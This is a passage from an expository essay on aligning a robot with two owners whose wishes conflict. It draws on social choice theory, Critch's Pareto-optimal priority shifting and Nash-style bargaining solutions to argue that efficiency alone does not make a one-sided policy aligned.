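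With more than two people, Arrow's non-dictatorship condition no longer guarantees that everyone has some influence. Suppose Ana's two sisters move in, and the three of them decide by majority vote what the robot does, without Ben. None of the sisters is a dictator, because the other two can outvote her, but the rule ignores Ben completely. Even with two owners, the condition offers little protection. If the robot follows Ana in everything except whether to park on Ben's seedlings, neither owner is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

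Arrow's non-dictatorship condition can also rule out a harmless arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that votes by majority. One member, Zelig, has no opinions and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. He and that neighbor always form a majority, so the committee's decisions always match his strict preferences. He is technically a dictator, though he controls nothing, because Arrow's definition requires only that a person's preferences agree with the result. The definition can misclassify people in this way unless the domain is unrestricted and the supposed dictator also prevails when everyone else disagrees.

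Even if we relax the demand for a complete ranking, so that strict social preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, Allan Gibbard showed that only oligarchies satisfy Arrow's other conditions. In an oligarchy, the group strictly prefers one outcome to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and never when any oligarch strictly prefers the reverse. If Ana and Ben are both oligarchs, the rule is the Pareto test, with a tie wherever that test gives no ranking.

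### How a party can lose its weight over time

So far the robot has treated Ben the same way from beginning to end. But his priority can also shrink while the robot works, even if he started as Ana's equal. Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy for two players with different beliefs gives more and more priority to the player who predicts the machine's observations better. Let $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ be the probabilities that the players assigned in advance to the observations $o$ that the machine has made. It must then choose what to do next by maximising

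$$w_1P_1(o)E_1(\pi \mid o) + w_2P_2(o)E_2(\pi \mid o).$$

The probabilities matter because each player judges the whole plan before it starts. A player's expected utility is the sum, over all possible observations, of the probability the player assigns to each observation multiplied by the utility of what the machine would then do. The best plan therefore favours each player in the circumstances that player thinks likely.

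Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each of them expects 27, more than the 20 they would get from sharing. A robot with fixed weights cannot do this, because the colour does not affect how much either player values a slice.

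In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) obtain the same shift in priorities using the strong definition of Pareto optimality. They claim that a policy is optimal if and only if it fits the formula. This is slightly overstated when one weight is zero, since P′ fits the formula by maximising Ana's utility but is not strongly efficient. Every strongly efficient policy still fits the formula.

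Ana and Ben could make a similar bet about the post. Ana is sure it has a 0.8 chance of coming before nine on any morning, and Ben is sure the chance is 0.2. Neither cares when it comes. The robot starts with equal weights, watches for two mornings and then permanently adopts one policy.

Suppose the post comes early on the first morning. Ana's weight becomes $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and Ben's becomes $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, so his share is 1/5. That is above the threshold of 1/6, so the robot would run Q if it had to choose now. If the post is early again on the second morning, the weights become 0.32 and 0.02. Ben's share falls to 1/17, which is below the threshold, so the robot runs P.

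| Early mornings out of two | Ben's share | Policy | Chance according to Ana | Chance according to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1/17 | P | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| One | 1/2 | Q | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| None | 16/17 | S | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Before the first morning, Ana expects 9.28 from this plan and Ben expects 7.36. Both prefer it to simply running Q, which would give Ana 9 and Ben 5.

After two early mornings, Ben's utility still has some weight, but no longer enough to influence the robot's choice. He would have to rate Q more than 16 points above P to change that choice, and his scale has only nine points. A party that starts with zero weight is worse off, because no record of good predictions can raise that weight. Critch doesn't expect two nations to agree to such an arrangement.

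Desai, Critch and Russell built a small agent of this kind and tested it in a simulated grid world (*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, 2018). One principal (a party on whose behalf the agent acts) wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move fails with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The first principal had been certain of those eight successes, while the second had given them a probability of about 0.17.

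In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and could never recover.

### Whether Ben's consent answers his complaint

Desai and colleagues worried that a losing principal might want to end the cooperation, so at each step they ran 100 simulations to estimate what that principal would expect from then on, given its own beliefs. The second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Since the principals were only sets of beliefs and goals in a program, the experiment shows when a principal would be tempted to quit but not how people would respond to that temptation. Critch and Russell say such contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties still uphold them once the bets are settled.

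If Ben objects when the robot settles on P, Ana can fairly reply that he was consulted and that the plan took his wishes into account. He knew the plan, preferred it to Q, and would have kept the robot in his garden for good if the post had been late twice. If people could withdraw whenever they lost a bet, nobody could make one, and both owners would have had to settle for less than they expected from the plan.

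But their agreement is weaker evidence for the plan than it looks. Each accepts the plan while believing that it is a bad deal for the other. By Ana's probabilities, it gives Ben an expected utility of 1.96, when he could have had 5 from Q. By Ben's, it gives Ana 3.28 instead of 9. Whatever the true chance of early post, the plan amounts to a lottery over P, Q and S, and no such lottery can be better than Q for both of them, because Q is efficient. So they agree on the plan only because at least one of them is wrong about that chance. When both owners prefer Q to T, by contrast, they agree about what the robot will do and each gains from it.

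How much Ben's consent should count therefore depends on where the disagreement came from. Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and have already revised their own in response. He calls this assumption unrealistic when one player knows that the other has observed things they haven't. If Ana and Ben have both just moved in and are guessing about the post, Ben has lost a fair bet, and I think his consent mostly answers any complaint he has. If Ana has watched the postman arrive for years and Ben doesn't know it, he has a legitimate complaint even though he agreed to every term.

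## What "aligned" means and whether the degenerate outcome qualifies

Researchers use "aligned" to describe what a machine is trying to do, how closely its preferences match somebody's, how its actions turn out for somebody, or how one way of choosing compares with another. Whether P counts as aligned depends on which sense is meant, but efficiency alone does not make P aligned under any of them.

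### Aligned with whom

In one of the best-known definitions, from Paul Christiano's essay *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This defines alignment relative to a particular operator. If the robot runs P because it is trying to do whatever Ana likes best, it is aligned with Ana but not with Ben, since it isn't trying to do what Ben wants. The question of whether the robot is aligned is therefore incomplete unless it specifies with whom.

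The definition concerns what the robot is trying to do, so its results don't determine whether it is aligned. Suppose the robot that runs T is trying to serve both owners but is bad at planning its day. It has a better claim to be aligned with Ben than the robot that runs P, although T is the only inefficient policy of the five. If Ben sold Ana's chairs and so wanted P himself, a robot that followed Ana alone would please him only by coincidence and still wouldn't be aligned with him.

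### Similar preferences

A different approach measures how far two sets of preferences agree. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies situations in which several people (the principals) each hand their decisions to a machine (an agent), and the machines then interact. In its example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a seafront road worth 2. Congestion costs each car 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the seafront. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they tossed a coin to decide which one takes the seafront, each would get 4 on average. So the result can be inefficient even when each car's preferences exactly match its passenger's.

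To measure the *individual alignment* of an agent with its principal, Sourbut and colleagues first put both utility functions on a standard scale, since the zero point and unit of each are arbitrary. They subtract a constant from each function and divide by a measure of its size. If $\hat{u}_\nu$ is the principal's standardised utility function and $u_\nu$ is the agent's, then

$$IA = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,m(\hat{u}_\nu - u_\nu),$$

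where $m$ measures the distance between the two. The score is 1 if the preferences are identical and 0 if they are exactly opposed.

For their experiments they subtract the average utility and use ordinary straight-line distance. Applied to the five policies, this turns Ana's utilities into 4, 3, 0, −6 and −1, and Ben's into −4.8, 0.2, 2.2, 4.2 and −1.8. Dividing each list by its length (about 7.87 for Ana and 6.99 for Ben) leaves two lists that are 1.88 apart, so a robot with Ana's preferences has an alignment of $1 - 0.94 = 0.06$ with Ben. The same calculation works for robots with other aims:

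| What the robot maximises | Alignment with Ana | Alignment with Ben | Policy it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 1 | 0.06 | P |
| Nine parts Ana's utility to one part Ben's | 0.97 | 0.07 | P |
| The reverse of Ben's utility | 0.66 | 0 | P |
| Both utilities, equally weighted | 0.50 | 0.36 | Q |

Three of these robots run P. One is devoted to Ana, one gives Ben a little weight, and one wants only to thwart him. P is Ana's best policy and Ben's worst, so a robot devoted to her and a robot that wants to thwart him both choose it. This measure scores a robot's preferences, and robots with quite different preferences can run P, so we can't use it to judge P itself.

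Sourbut and colleagues also define *collective alignment*, which compares each player's preferences with those of an imaginary player who wants only the highest total welfare. For Ana and Ben it is about 0.06 whichever policy the robot runs, because it measures the conflict between the owners. If both could have their favourite policy at once, they would average 9.5 on the scales in the table, but the most they can average in practice is 7, under Q, however good the robot is.

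They call agents fully capable, individually and collectively, when the agents achieve the highest average utility available on their own scales. Under their Proposition 3, if each of these agents is also perfectly aligned with its principal, the result is Pareto-optimal for the principals. But it may not give the principals the highest average welfare. That requires the agents' utility scales to be in the same proportion to one another as the principals' scales are.

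Suppose Ana and Ben each have a software agent, and the two agents decide together what the robot does. Ben's agent uses his numbers from the table, while Ana's uses hers multiplied by ten. Both agents are still perfectly aligned with their owners, but on these scales P has a higher total than Q, so they choose P.

P can therefore occur even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its own principal, including Ben's agent with Ben. Sourbut and colleagues note that the relative sizes of the agents' utilities act as a notion of fairness, which determines which efficient outcome is selected. This notion may differ from the one built into the principals' scales. In their simulations of 100,000 games, when the agents' proportions differed from the principals', the principals could lose welfare even though the agents were perfectly aligned and had done as well as possible as measured by their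 own utilities.

Even the condition on scales doesn't always protect Ben. If Ana's points really are worth ten times as much as his, her agent is correctly calibrated and P is the best policy for the two of them together.

### Effects on each owner

Alignment can also refer to what a player does for somebody, regardless of its motives. One measure for two-player games takes the utility that a player's action gives the other party and locates it between the worst and the best that the player could have done. Once Ana and Ben have set up the robot they have no further moves, so the measure reduces to

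$$a_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \min_y u_i(y)}{\max_y u_i(y) - \min_y u_i(y)},$$

where $x$ is the policy the robot runs and $y$ ranges over the policies it could have run.

| Policy | Score for Ana | Score for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| R | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| S | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.50 | 0.33 |

P is maximally aligned with Ana and maximally misaligned with Ben. Rescaling either owner's utilities doesn't change the scores.

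Other options do affect the scores. P′, in which the robot works for Ana and then parks on Ben's seedlings, is worth −1 to Ben. Adding P′ to the options raises his score for P from 0 to 0.1. If the robot could also do something worth −1000 to him, his score for P would rise above 0.99, even though in P the robot would still do nothing for him all day. A high score can mean that the robot helped Ben, or only that it didn't do something terrible to him.

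The measure may also not capture alignment at all. When people call an AI aligned with them, they usually expect it to act in their interests across many situations, but the score covers a single choice. A robot that could not take orders would still score 1 for Ana if it happened to run P.

### Comparing alignment party by party

Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, use the term "Pareto optimal alignment" for outcomes where nobody can raise one party's score without lowering another's. They treat a value as a preference between states of the world, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a player's alignment as the average of these preferences over a course of play.

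The test case is a prisoner's dilemma that two players, α and β, play ten times. Each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets 0. For a player who values personal gain, rewards of 0, 3, 6 and 9 count as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1.

Suppose α always defects and β always cooperates. Then α's alignment is 1, the maximum, and β's is −1, the minimum. Any change that helped β would lower α's alignment, so by definition this is a Pareto optimal alignment. It is P in another setting. The definition implies only that nobody can raise one player's score without lowering the other's, though the phrase could easily suggest that the outcome is aligned with both players. Montes and Sierra do not claim that exploiting β is aligned with β, and their own measure gives the outcome a score of −1 for β.

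The result also depends on the value being measured. If both players care about equality of wealth, the same exploitation scores −1 for each. Constant defection then scores 1 for both, as high as constant cooperation, even though it earns each player half as much. So the Pareto test can exclude P if the modeller has already built an objection to P into both players' values, but it can then accept an outcome that leaves both needlessly poor.

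*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) compares choice rules instead of outcomes. In its model, each person chooses each option with some probability. The *agreement* between a rule and a person is the probability that they would choose the same option if they chose independently. One rule is *more aligned* than another if its agreement with every person is at least as high.

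Suppose Ana, choosing among the five policies, would pick P nine times in ten and Q the other time, while Ben would pick S nine times in ten and R the other time. "Run P" has an agreement of 0.9 with Ana, "run Q" has 0.1, and both have 0 with Ben. "Run P" is therefore more aligned than "run Q". This is odd because Q gives Ben 5 and gives Ana only 1 less than P does.

This happens because agreement counts only exact matches. Q is a compromise, Ana's second choice and Ben's third, and it scores badly because neither would pick it for themselves. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey work with choices in this way because they want a method that does not depend on comparing the strength of different people's preferences. As a result, the comparison here leaves out how much Ben would gain.

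A dictatorial rule that always picks Ana's most likely choice does very well on this comparison. Wherever she has a single most likely choice, every other rule agrees with her less often, so none can be more aligned.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey call a deterministic dictatorship unfair because it ignores everyone but one person. They introduce a separate requirement that a rule be *responsive*, meaning that it must sometimes choose every option that anyone would sometimes choose. A rule that always picks P fails this requirement because Ben would sometimes choose S or R.

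Responsiveness is a weak requirement. A rule that copies Ana's choice 999 times in a thousand and Ben's the other time meets it, even though Ben gains less than a hundredth of a point on average. Copying each owner half the time, a version of the random dictatorship defended in the paper, treats the two alike but gives Ana about 5.3 points and Ben about 4.7, and both would do better under R. It also isn't as aligned as possible by the paper's own measure, since it agrees with each owner 41 per cent of the time, while a coin toss between P and S agrees with each 45 per cent of the time. The coin toss is not responsive, though, because it never selects Q or R.

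### The argument that P is aligned

None of these authors argues that P is aligned because it is efficient. Critch requires efficiency and leaves the parties to negotiate their priorities. Sourbut and colleagues describe the result of perfect individual alignment as "(merely) on the Pareto frontier", the set of efficient outcomes. For both, efficiency leaves something still to settle. Still, the inference is tempting enough to be worth setting out:

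1. Ana and Ben want incompatible things, so no robot can do everything that both of them want.
2. When wishes conflict, a robot is aligned if it never passes up a chance to do more for one owner at no cost to the other.
3. A robot that runs an efficient policy never passes up such a chance.
4. P is efficient.

It follows that a robot running P is aligned. The facts about Ana, Ben and P are correct, and the claim about efficient policies is true by definition, so the only premise open to dispute is the claim about what alignment requires when wishes conflict.

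The best defence of that claim is that any further demand would take sides, but a robot that runs P already takes Ana's side. To prefer Q to P, somebody must decide that Ben's 5 points matter more than Ana's 1, and an engineer has no special authority to decide that. This lack of authority is a reason to ask the owners how to settle the conflict, not a reason to settle it entirely in Ana's favour.

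The difficulty is clearer in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose the robot has ten hours to divide between the workshop and the garden, and each hour is worth one point to whoever gets it. Ana gets $x$ and Ben gets $10 - x$. Every division is efficient because the total is always ten. Sourbut and colleagues put such games at the extreme where players' preferences are least alike, yet every outcome passes the test for alignment. So does every robot, including one that obeys Ana, one that obeys Ben, one that works wherever the sun is shining, and one that gives Ana all ten hours in order to hurt Ben.

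A defender can fairly reply that this conflates the owners' alignment with each other and the robot's alignment with them. A low score for the owners' collective alignment is compatible with a high score for the robot's alignment with either one. Similarly, someone who deliberately loses a game of chess to please a child serves the child's wishes perfectly, even though chess is a game of pure conflict.

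The reply explains how a robot can be aligned with somebody in a game of pure conflict. But Pareto efficiency still doesn't work as a test of alignment, because every robot passes it in this game, including the malicious one. The builder therefore can't learn anything about the robot's aims from the result.

The inference probably seems natural because it works when there is only one person to serve. For a single owner, a Pareto-efficient policy is the owner's favourite, or one of them if several tie, so the robot has done as well for its owner as it could. The same holds for several owners who rank every policy and lottery alike. Once they disagree, a policy can be efficient because it is somebody's favourite, and we can't tell from its efficiency whose favourite it is.

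### The argument that P is not aligned

The opposing argument begins with the robot's job:

1. A robot that works for two owners is aligned only if it is aligned with each of them.
2. A robot is not aligned with an owner if it acts without regard to what that owner wants.
3. The robot runs P without regard to what Ben wants.

It follows that the robot is not aligned. The weak point is the requirement of alignment with each owner, which needs a standard. If the standard is perfect alignment, no robot could meet it. Sourbut and colleagues require any measure of individual alignment to count two players as perfectly aligned only if their preferences are identical, and Ana and Ben have different preferences, so no robot can be perfectly aligned with both. By that standard Q and R are misaligned too, so the argument is no longer an objection to P in particular.

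The argument works better if it requires only a reasonable degree of alignment with each owner, but then someone must say how much is reasonable. Using the scores for effects, any minimum above zero excludes P and S. A minimum of 0.5 for each owner also excludes T, leaving Q and R. A minimum of 0.6 leaves only R. No option meets a minimum of 0.75, even if the robot can choose by lottery.

We can't tell which of these minimums is right from the idea of alignment alone. An argument for one half over one tenth would be about what Ana and Ben owe each other, or how strong a claim each has on the robot. We can be more confident that P fails than that any particular minimum is right, because P fails all of them, at least as long as no option on the list is worse for Ben than P.

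The claim that the robot acts without regard to Ben is about how it chooses, so the argument counts only against a robot that runs P while giving Ben's utility no weight. It would not apply to a robot that gave his utility 15 per cent of the weight and still ran P, even though Ben would be no better off.

T is a useful check on both arguments. According to the efficiency argument, a robot that runs P is aligned, and we can't use that argument to defend one that runs T. But Ben gets 3 from T and nothing from P, so it would be strange to prefer P if the question is whether the robot is aligned with *Ben*.

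Sourbut and colleagues' distinction between alignment and capabilities explains what has gone wrong. A robot that gives both owners equal weight might run T because it can't plan a day's work. It would have the same aims as the robot that runs Q, so its alignment would be 0.50 with Ana and 0.36 with Ben, and it would need better planning software. A robot that runs P for Ana's sake already plans well, so Ben could get a better outcome only by changing its aims. Checking for Pareto efficiency would reveal the first robot's poor planning but not the second robot's neglect of Ben.

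Efficiency is still worth requiring, but when two owners disagree, requiring it mostly catches incompetence. A robot can try to serve both owners and still reach an inefficient outcome, or reach an efficient one while ignoring one of them.

### Aligned but unjust

Some people will accept all of this and still call P aligned, because the robot does precisely what Ana wants. They see Ben's complaint as one about justice. In their view, technical success and fair treatment are separate matters, and using one word for both makes each harder to discuss.

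There are good reasons to define alignment separately from fairness. A machine that faithfully carries out a tyrant's orders poses a different danger from one that pursues aims nobody gave it, and needs a different remedy. Better training might fix the second machine, but it would only make the first more effective. If "aligned" also meant "fair", every dispute about who should get a shared robot in the evening would become a dispute about whether the robot was defective.

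But the "aligned but unjust" view depends on Ana being the person in Christiano's definition. P is aligned with Ana because it is her favourite, not because it is efficient. Q is also efficient, but it is less than perfectly aligned with her. So the view supports calling P *aligned with Ana*, but not simply *aligned*.

Ignoring Ben's interests matters most when the robot is supposed to work for him too. If the robot kept a neighbour awake by sanding chairs at midnight, the neighbour might complain that this was unjust, even though the robot was doing its job. But if two business partners hire a solicitor who acts for only one of them, the solicitor has treated the other unjustly and has also failed to do the job they both hired a solicitor for. Ben can make both complaints about the robot.

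Whether Ben is like the partner or the neighbour depends on whose wishes have a claim on the robot. We can't settle this by measuring alignment, because every measure starts from a list of parties. If the list contains only Ana, the robot that runs P to please her is aligned with everyone on it. If it contains both owners, calling the robot "aligned but unjust" understates the problem, and it is more accurate to call it aligned with Ana and misaligned with Ben.

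### Shared values and trade

Even if the robot runs Q, Ana might have different reasons for allowing it. She may want Ben's vegetables to do well, or she may give up the robot in the evenings because he pays half the electricity bill and would otherwise stop paying. Ben gets 5 in either case. Sourbut and colleagues separate these cases by distinguishing collective alignment, which is similarity of preferences, from collective capabilities, which are whatever lets players cooperate despite their differences, such as commitments, communication and institutions.

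Shared values can change which outcomes are efficient. Suppose Ana comes to care about Ben's garden, and each point he gets is worth 0.3 of a point to her on the scales in the table. P is still worth 10 to her, but Q is now worth $9 + 0.3 \times 5 = 10.5$. Both owners now prefer Q, so P is no longer efficient, and no separate rule is needed to protect Ben from it.

Trade doesn't change Ana's preferences. P is still efficient and still her favourite, and she accepts Q only because of what Ben can offer or withhold. Montes and Sierra's simulations show how much this can depend on the terms. In one case, α values equality and β values only personal gain. Each round, α copies β's previous move (tit-for-tat), while β cooperates with a fixed probability $p$. After the first round, β's average reward is $3 + 3p$, so β does best by always cooperating, and both players then get 6.

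But β cooperates only because α would copy a defection. If α becomes more forgiving and defects only after a round in which both defected, α soon cooperates almost all the time. β's average reward then approaches $9 - 3p$, so β does best by cooperating only rarely. β has the same values in both cases, and it doesn't care about α in either.

An observer who saw only the rounds against tit-for-tat might well call β aligned with α. A robot that runs Q because of a deal between its owners could mislead an observer in the same way. If Ben loses his job and can no longer pay his share, Ana has no reason of her own to keep lending him the robot, and she would again choose P.

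## Minimum guarantees and bargaining solutions

When Ana lends Ben the robot only because he pays half the electricity bill, his ability to stop paying protects him. Economists who study bargaining start from this kind of protection by asking what utility each party would have if they reached no agreement. They call those utilities the *disagreement point*.

The smallest addition to efficiency is *individual rationality*, which requires that each party get at least what it would get if the parties failed to agree. That fallback outcome is called the disagreement point. Suppose that if Ana and Ben can't agree, the manufacturer takes the robot back and pays each a refund worth 2 points. The disagreement point is then (2, 2). P gives Ben 0 and S gives Ana 0, so both policies fail. Q, R and T pass, but T is inefficient, so only Q and R meet both requirements.

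If there is no refund, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and P gives Ben exactly what he would have had anyway. P therefore satisfies individual rationality, except in its strict form, which requires everyone to end up *above* the disagreement point.

Even the strict form requires very little. A lottery with a 99 per cent chance of P and a 1 per cent chance of Q gives Ben 0.05, which satisfies it. With the refund, a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of P gives him exactly 2 and passes the ordinary test. Individual rationality guarantees Ben only the value of his alternative, and the robot may give him hardly anything more.

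*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) bases the requirement on a veto, since any party can bring about disagreement by refusing to consent. Ben has no veto if Ana programs the robot while he is out. The requirement may still be a good one, but somebody then has to impose it on Ana.

### Nash's axioms

Individual rationality allows a wide range of outcomes. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) looked for a rule that would select one and tell two people how much each should expect from a chance to cooperate. He assumed that both are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well.

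One of Nash's examples contains an outcome much like P. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They have no money, so they can only swap. If Bill gave his book for the pen, the toy and the knife, he would gain 18 points and Jack would gain none. That deal is efficient and leaves Jack no worse off than if they hadn't traded. Under Nash's solution, Bill also gives Jack the whip, the ball and the bat, so Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5.

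Nash reached this solution from four conditions on the rule:

- Efficiency: the rule always selects an outcome that is at least weakly efficient.
- Scale invariance: changing the units of either party's utilities makes no difference to the outcome.
- Contraction independence: if the rule selects an outcome from a large set, and some of the *other* options disappear, it still selects that outcome.
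- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.

Kıbrıs calls the third condition "contraction independence". Nash's successors often call it "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is confusing because Arrow's theorem has a different condition with that name.

Only one rule satisfies all four. Among the outcomes that leave neither party below the disagreement point $(d_1, d_2)$, it selects the one that maximises the product of their gains:

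$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2).$$

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the product is 45 for Q, 42 for R and zero for P and S. The Nash solution is a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Q and a 1/4 chance of R, which gives Ana 8.25 and Ben 5.5, for a slightly higher product of about 45.4.

### The condition that excludes P

A serial dictatorship with Ana first is efficient. It doesn't depend on the units used to measure anyone's utility, and removing options that Ana didn't choose never changes her choice. It violates only one of Nash's conditions, symmetry. When the owners have only ten equally valuable hours to divide, their positions are interchangeable, so symmetry requires five hours each, but the serial dictatorship gives Ana all ten.

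In the original table the owners' positions are not interchangeable, so symmetry doesn't exclude P directly. The other conditions are needed to extend it to this case. Divide Ana's utilities by 8.25 and Ben's by 5.5, so that the Nash solution is worth 1 to each of them:

| Policy | Ana, rescaled | Ben, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.21 | 0 | 1.21 |
| Q | 1.09 | 0.91 | 2 |
| R | 0.73 | 1.27 | 2 |
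| S | 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

The owners' utilities never total more than 2. A more flexible robot could deliver any two non-negative utilities that total 2 or less. The owners would then be interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency would select (1, 1). The real robot can deliver only some of those pairs, but (1, 1) is one of them, so by contraction independence the rule must still select it. Nash's general proof works the same way, with a square in place of this triangle of pairs.

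So P fails because of symmetry, which Nash justified by assuming that the two parties have equal bargaining skill. He wasn't claiming that it would be wrong to ignore Ben. If Ben is a hopeless negotiator, the assumption is false, and Nash's formula no longer reliably predicts what Ben will get.

Kıbrıs contrasts this predictive reading of a bargaining rule with one that treats the rule as a recommendation to the parties, like an arbitrator's. The robot's designer needs the second reading, under which symmetry means that neither owner should get more just because of who they are. This is a mild moral assumption, and it doesn't follow from efficiency.

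### A minimum guarantee in place of efficiency

Given some of Nash's other conditions, a guarantee that everyone gets something turns out to imply efficiency.

In *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Roth (1977) replaces Nash's efficiency condition with strict individual rationality and shows that the Nash solution is still the only rule that satisfies the axioms. The main step is a lemma, proved without symmetry, that any rule satisfying scale invariance, contraction independence and strict individual rationality is strongly efficient. Nash had assumed only weak efficiency.

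The robot example shows why. Suppose such a rule selected T, worth (5, 3), although Q, worth (9, 5), is available. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by 5/9 and all of Ben's by 3/5 makes Q worth (5, 3) and shrinks the whole set of attainable utilities. If the parties can always throw utility away, the smaller set lies inside the original one.

The rule selected (5, 3) from the original set, and (5, 3) is still available in the smaller one, so contraction independence requires it to select (5, 3) again. But scale invariance requires it to select the point T has become, about (2.8, 1.8). It can't select both, so no such rule selects T.

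The argument fails if a party gets zero, because scaling down zero still gives zero. A rule under which the parties never agree, and always get (0, 0), satisfies every condition except the strict guarantee. Roth notes that ordinary individual rationality is enough for his theorem if one excludes that rule separately, but not for the lemma.

An outcome with a minimum guarantee can still be inefficient. T, for example, gives both owners more than (0, 0) but is wasteful. Roth's result doesn't rule this out because it is about rules that behave consistently across every bargaining problem.

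### Unequal bargaining power

Without symmetry, the parties can have different amounts of bargaining power. If Ben's share of the power is $p$ and the disagreement point is (0, 0), the rule maximises

$$u_1^{\,1-p}\,u_2^{\,p}.$$

This family includes P only if $p$ can be zero, and sources disagree on whether it can. *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights* credits the result to Harsanyi and Selten (1972) and Kalai (1977) and requires every party's power to be positive. Kıbrıs allows any power from 0 to 1. If Ben's power is 0, the rule maximises Ana's utility among the outcomes that leave him no worse off than disagreement, and the robot runs P.

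Kıbrıs is right that Nash's other three conditions allow this, since the rule that selects Ana's favourite satisfies all of them. They also allow a worse rule, which gives Ana her favourite even when that leaves Ben *below* the disagreement point, so individual rationality has to be a separate requirement. That requirement must be strict to exclude P as well, and every party then has positive power.

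A small share of bargaining power gets Ben much more than the same share of the weight in a sum. With 15 per cent of the weight in a sum, he got nothing, but any share of bargaining power from 10 to about 45 per cent gives him Q for certain. Even 1 per cent gives him 0.5, the equivalent of a one-in-ten chance of Q. This is because the product responds to proportional changes, and any move away from zero is an enormous proportional gain for Ben.

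In general, if Ben has a share $p$ of the power, he gets at least a share $p$ of the most he could gain from any agreement Ana would accept. Someone who sets $p$ close to zero can still leave him with almost nothing.

### Three ways to divide the gain

With equal power, the Nash solution guarantees each owner at least half of the most they could gain. This is because the two utilities in the rescaled table never total more than 2, so neither owner can get more than 2 unless the other falls below zero. The Nash solution gives each of them 1. Ben's best policy is worth 9 to him, so he is guaranteed at least 4.5, and he gets 5.5.

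The guarantee is measured in utility, which depends on Ben's attitude to risk. Kıbrıs illustrates this with a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on a tariff between 0 and 1, which the country wants high and the Union wants low. If both are neutral about risk, the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2. If the country becomes more averse to risk, and its utility is now the square root of the tariff, the solution falls to 1/3. The country still gets more than half of its maximum utility (about 0.58 out of 1), but only a third of the maximum tariff. If Ben is averse to risk, he could lose garden time in the same way.

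Contraction independence is also open to dispute. If the robot lost the ability to run S, the Nash solution would not change, even though the best Ben could hope for would fall from 9 to 7. One could argue that he has lost something to bargain with and should expect less, or that Ana was never going to agree to S, so losing it does not weaken his position.

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* does take the best outcomes into account. It gives each party the same fraction of the most they could gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Ana's best is 10 and Ben's is 9. A lottery with about a 34 per cent chance of Q and 66 per cent of R gives them 7.02 and 6.32, about 70 per cent of their best outcomes. Without S, they would get about 8.05 and 5.63.

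This rule also guarantees each party at least half of their maximum gain, since tossing a coin between their favourite options would give them that much. Its weakness is that an extreme option nobody expects to use can change the result if it is somebody's favourite.

*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) takes a position between the two. It requires consistency only when removing options leaves each party's maximum unchanged, so removing S could affect Ben's share. The resulting rules still maximise a weighted product of utilities, but each utility is measured as a fraction of that party's maximum.

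The *egalitarian solution* gives the parties equal gains, as large as possible. For the robot, this is a lottery with a 1/5 chance of Q and a 4/5 chance of R, worth 6.6 points to each. Of the three solutions, it is the best for Ben, but calling the gains "equal" is meaningful only if Ana's points and his are comparable. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, notes that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't need this comparison, while some others, including one of Kalai's, do.

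The dependence on units can hurt Ben. Multiplying all his utilities by a hundred leaves the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky lotteries unchanged, but the egalitarian solution becomes a lottery with a 98 per cent chance of P, because a 2 per cent chance of Q is now enough to match Ana's gain of almost 10. If the new units are right, and each of Ben's original points is worth a hundred of Ana's, equal gains require this lottery. If they are wrong, the rule nearly ignores Ben while appearing to treat him equally.

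All three solutions are lotteries between Q and R. A weighted sum can't distinguish them, because the weights that make any one of them optimal (3/5 for Ben) make all three optimal.

### How the baseline changes the result

The results so far depend largely on the disagreement point, which was set at (0, 0) for convenience. Suppose instead that Ana already owns an old robot that does most of what she wants. Without an agreement, she would have 9 and Ben would have 0. The Nash solution is now an even chance of P or Q, which gives Ana 9.5 and Ben 2.5.

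Ben still gets the guaranteed half of his maximum gain. But Ana will not accept less than 9, so the most he can get is now 5. His preferences and the available policies have not changed, but he has lost more than half of his share because Ana started out better off.

| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (8.25, 5.5) | (7.02, 6.32) | (6.6, 6.6) |
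| (2, 2) | (7.75, 5.83) | (7.11, 6.26) | (6.6, 6.6) |
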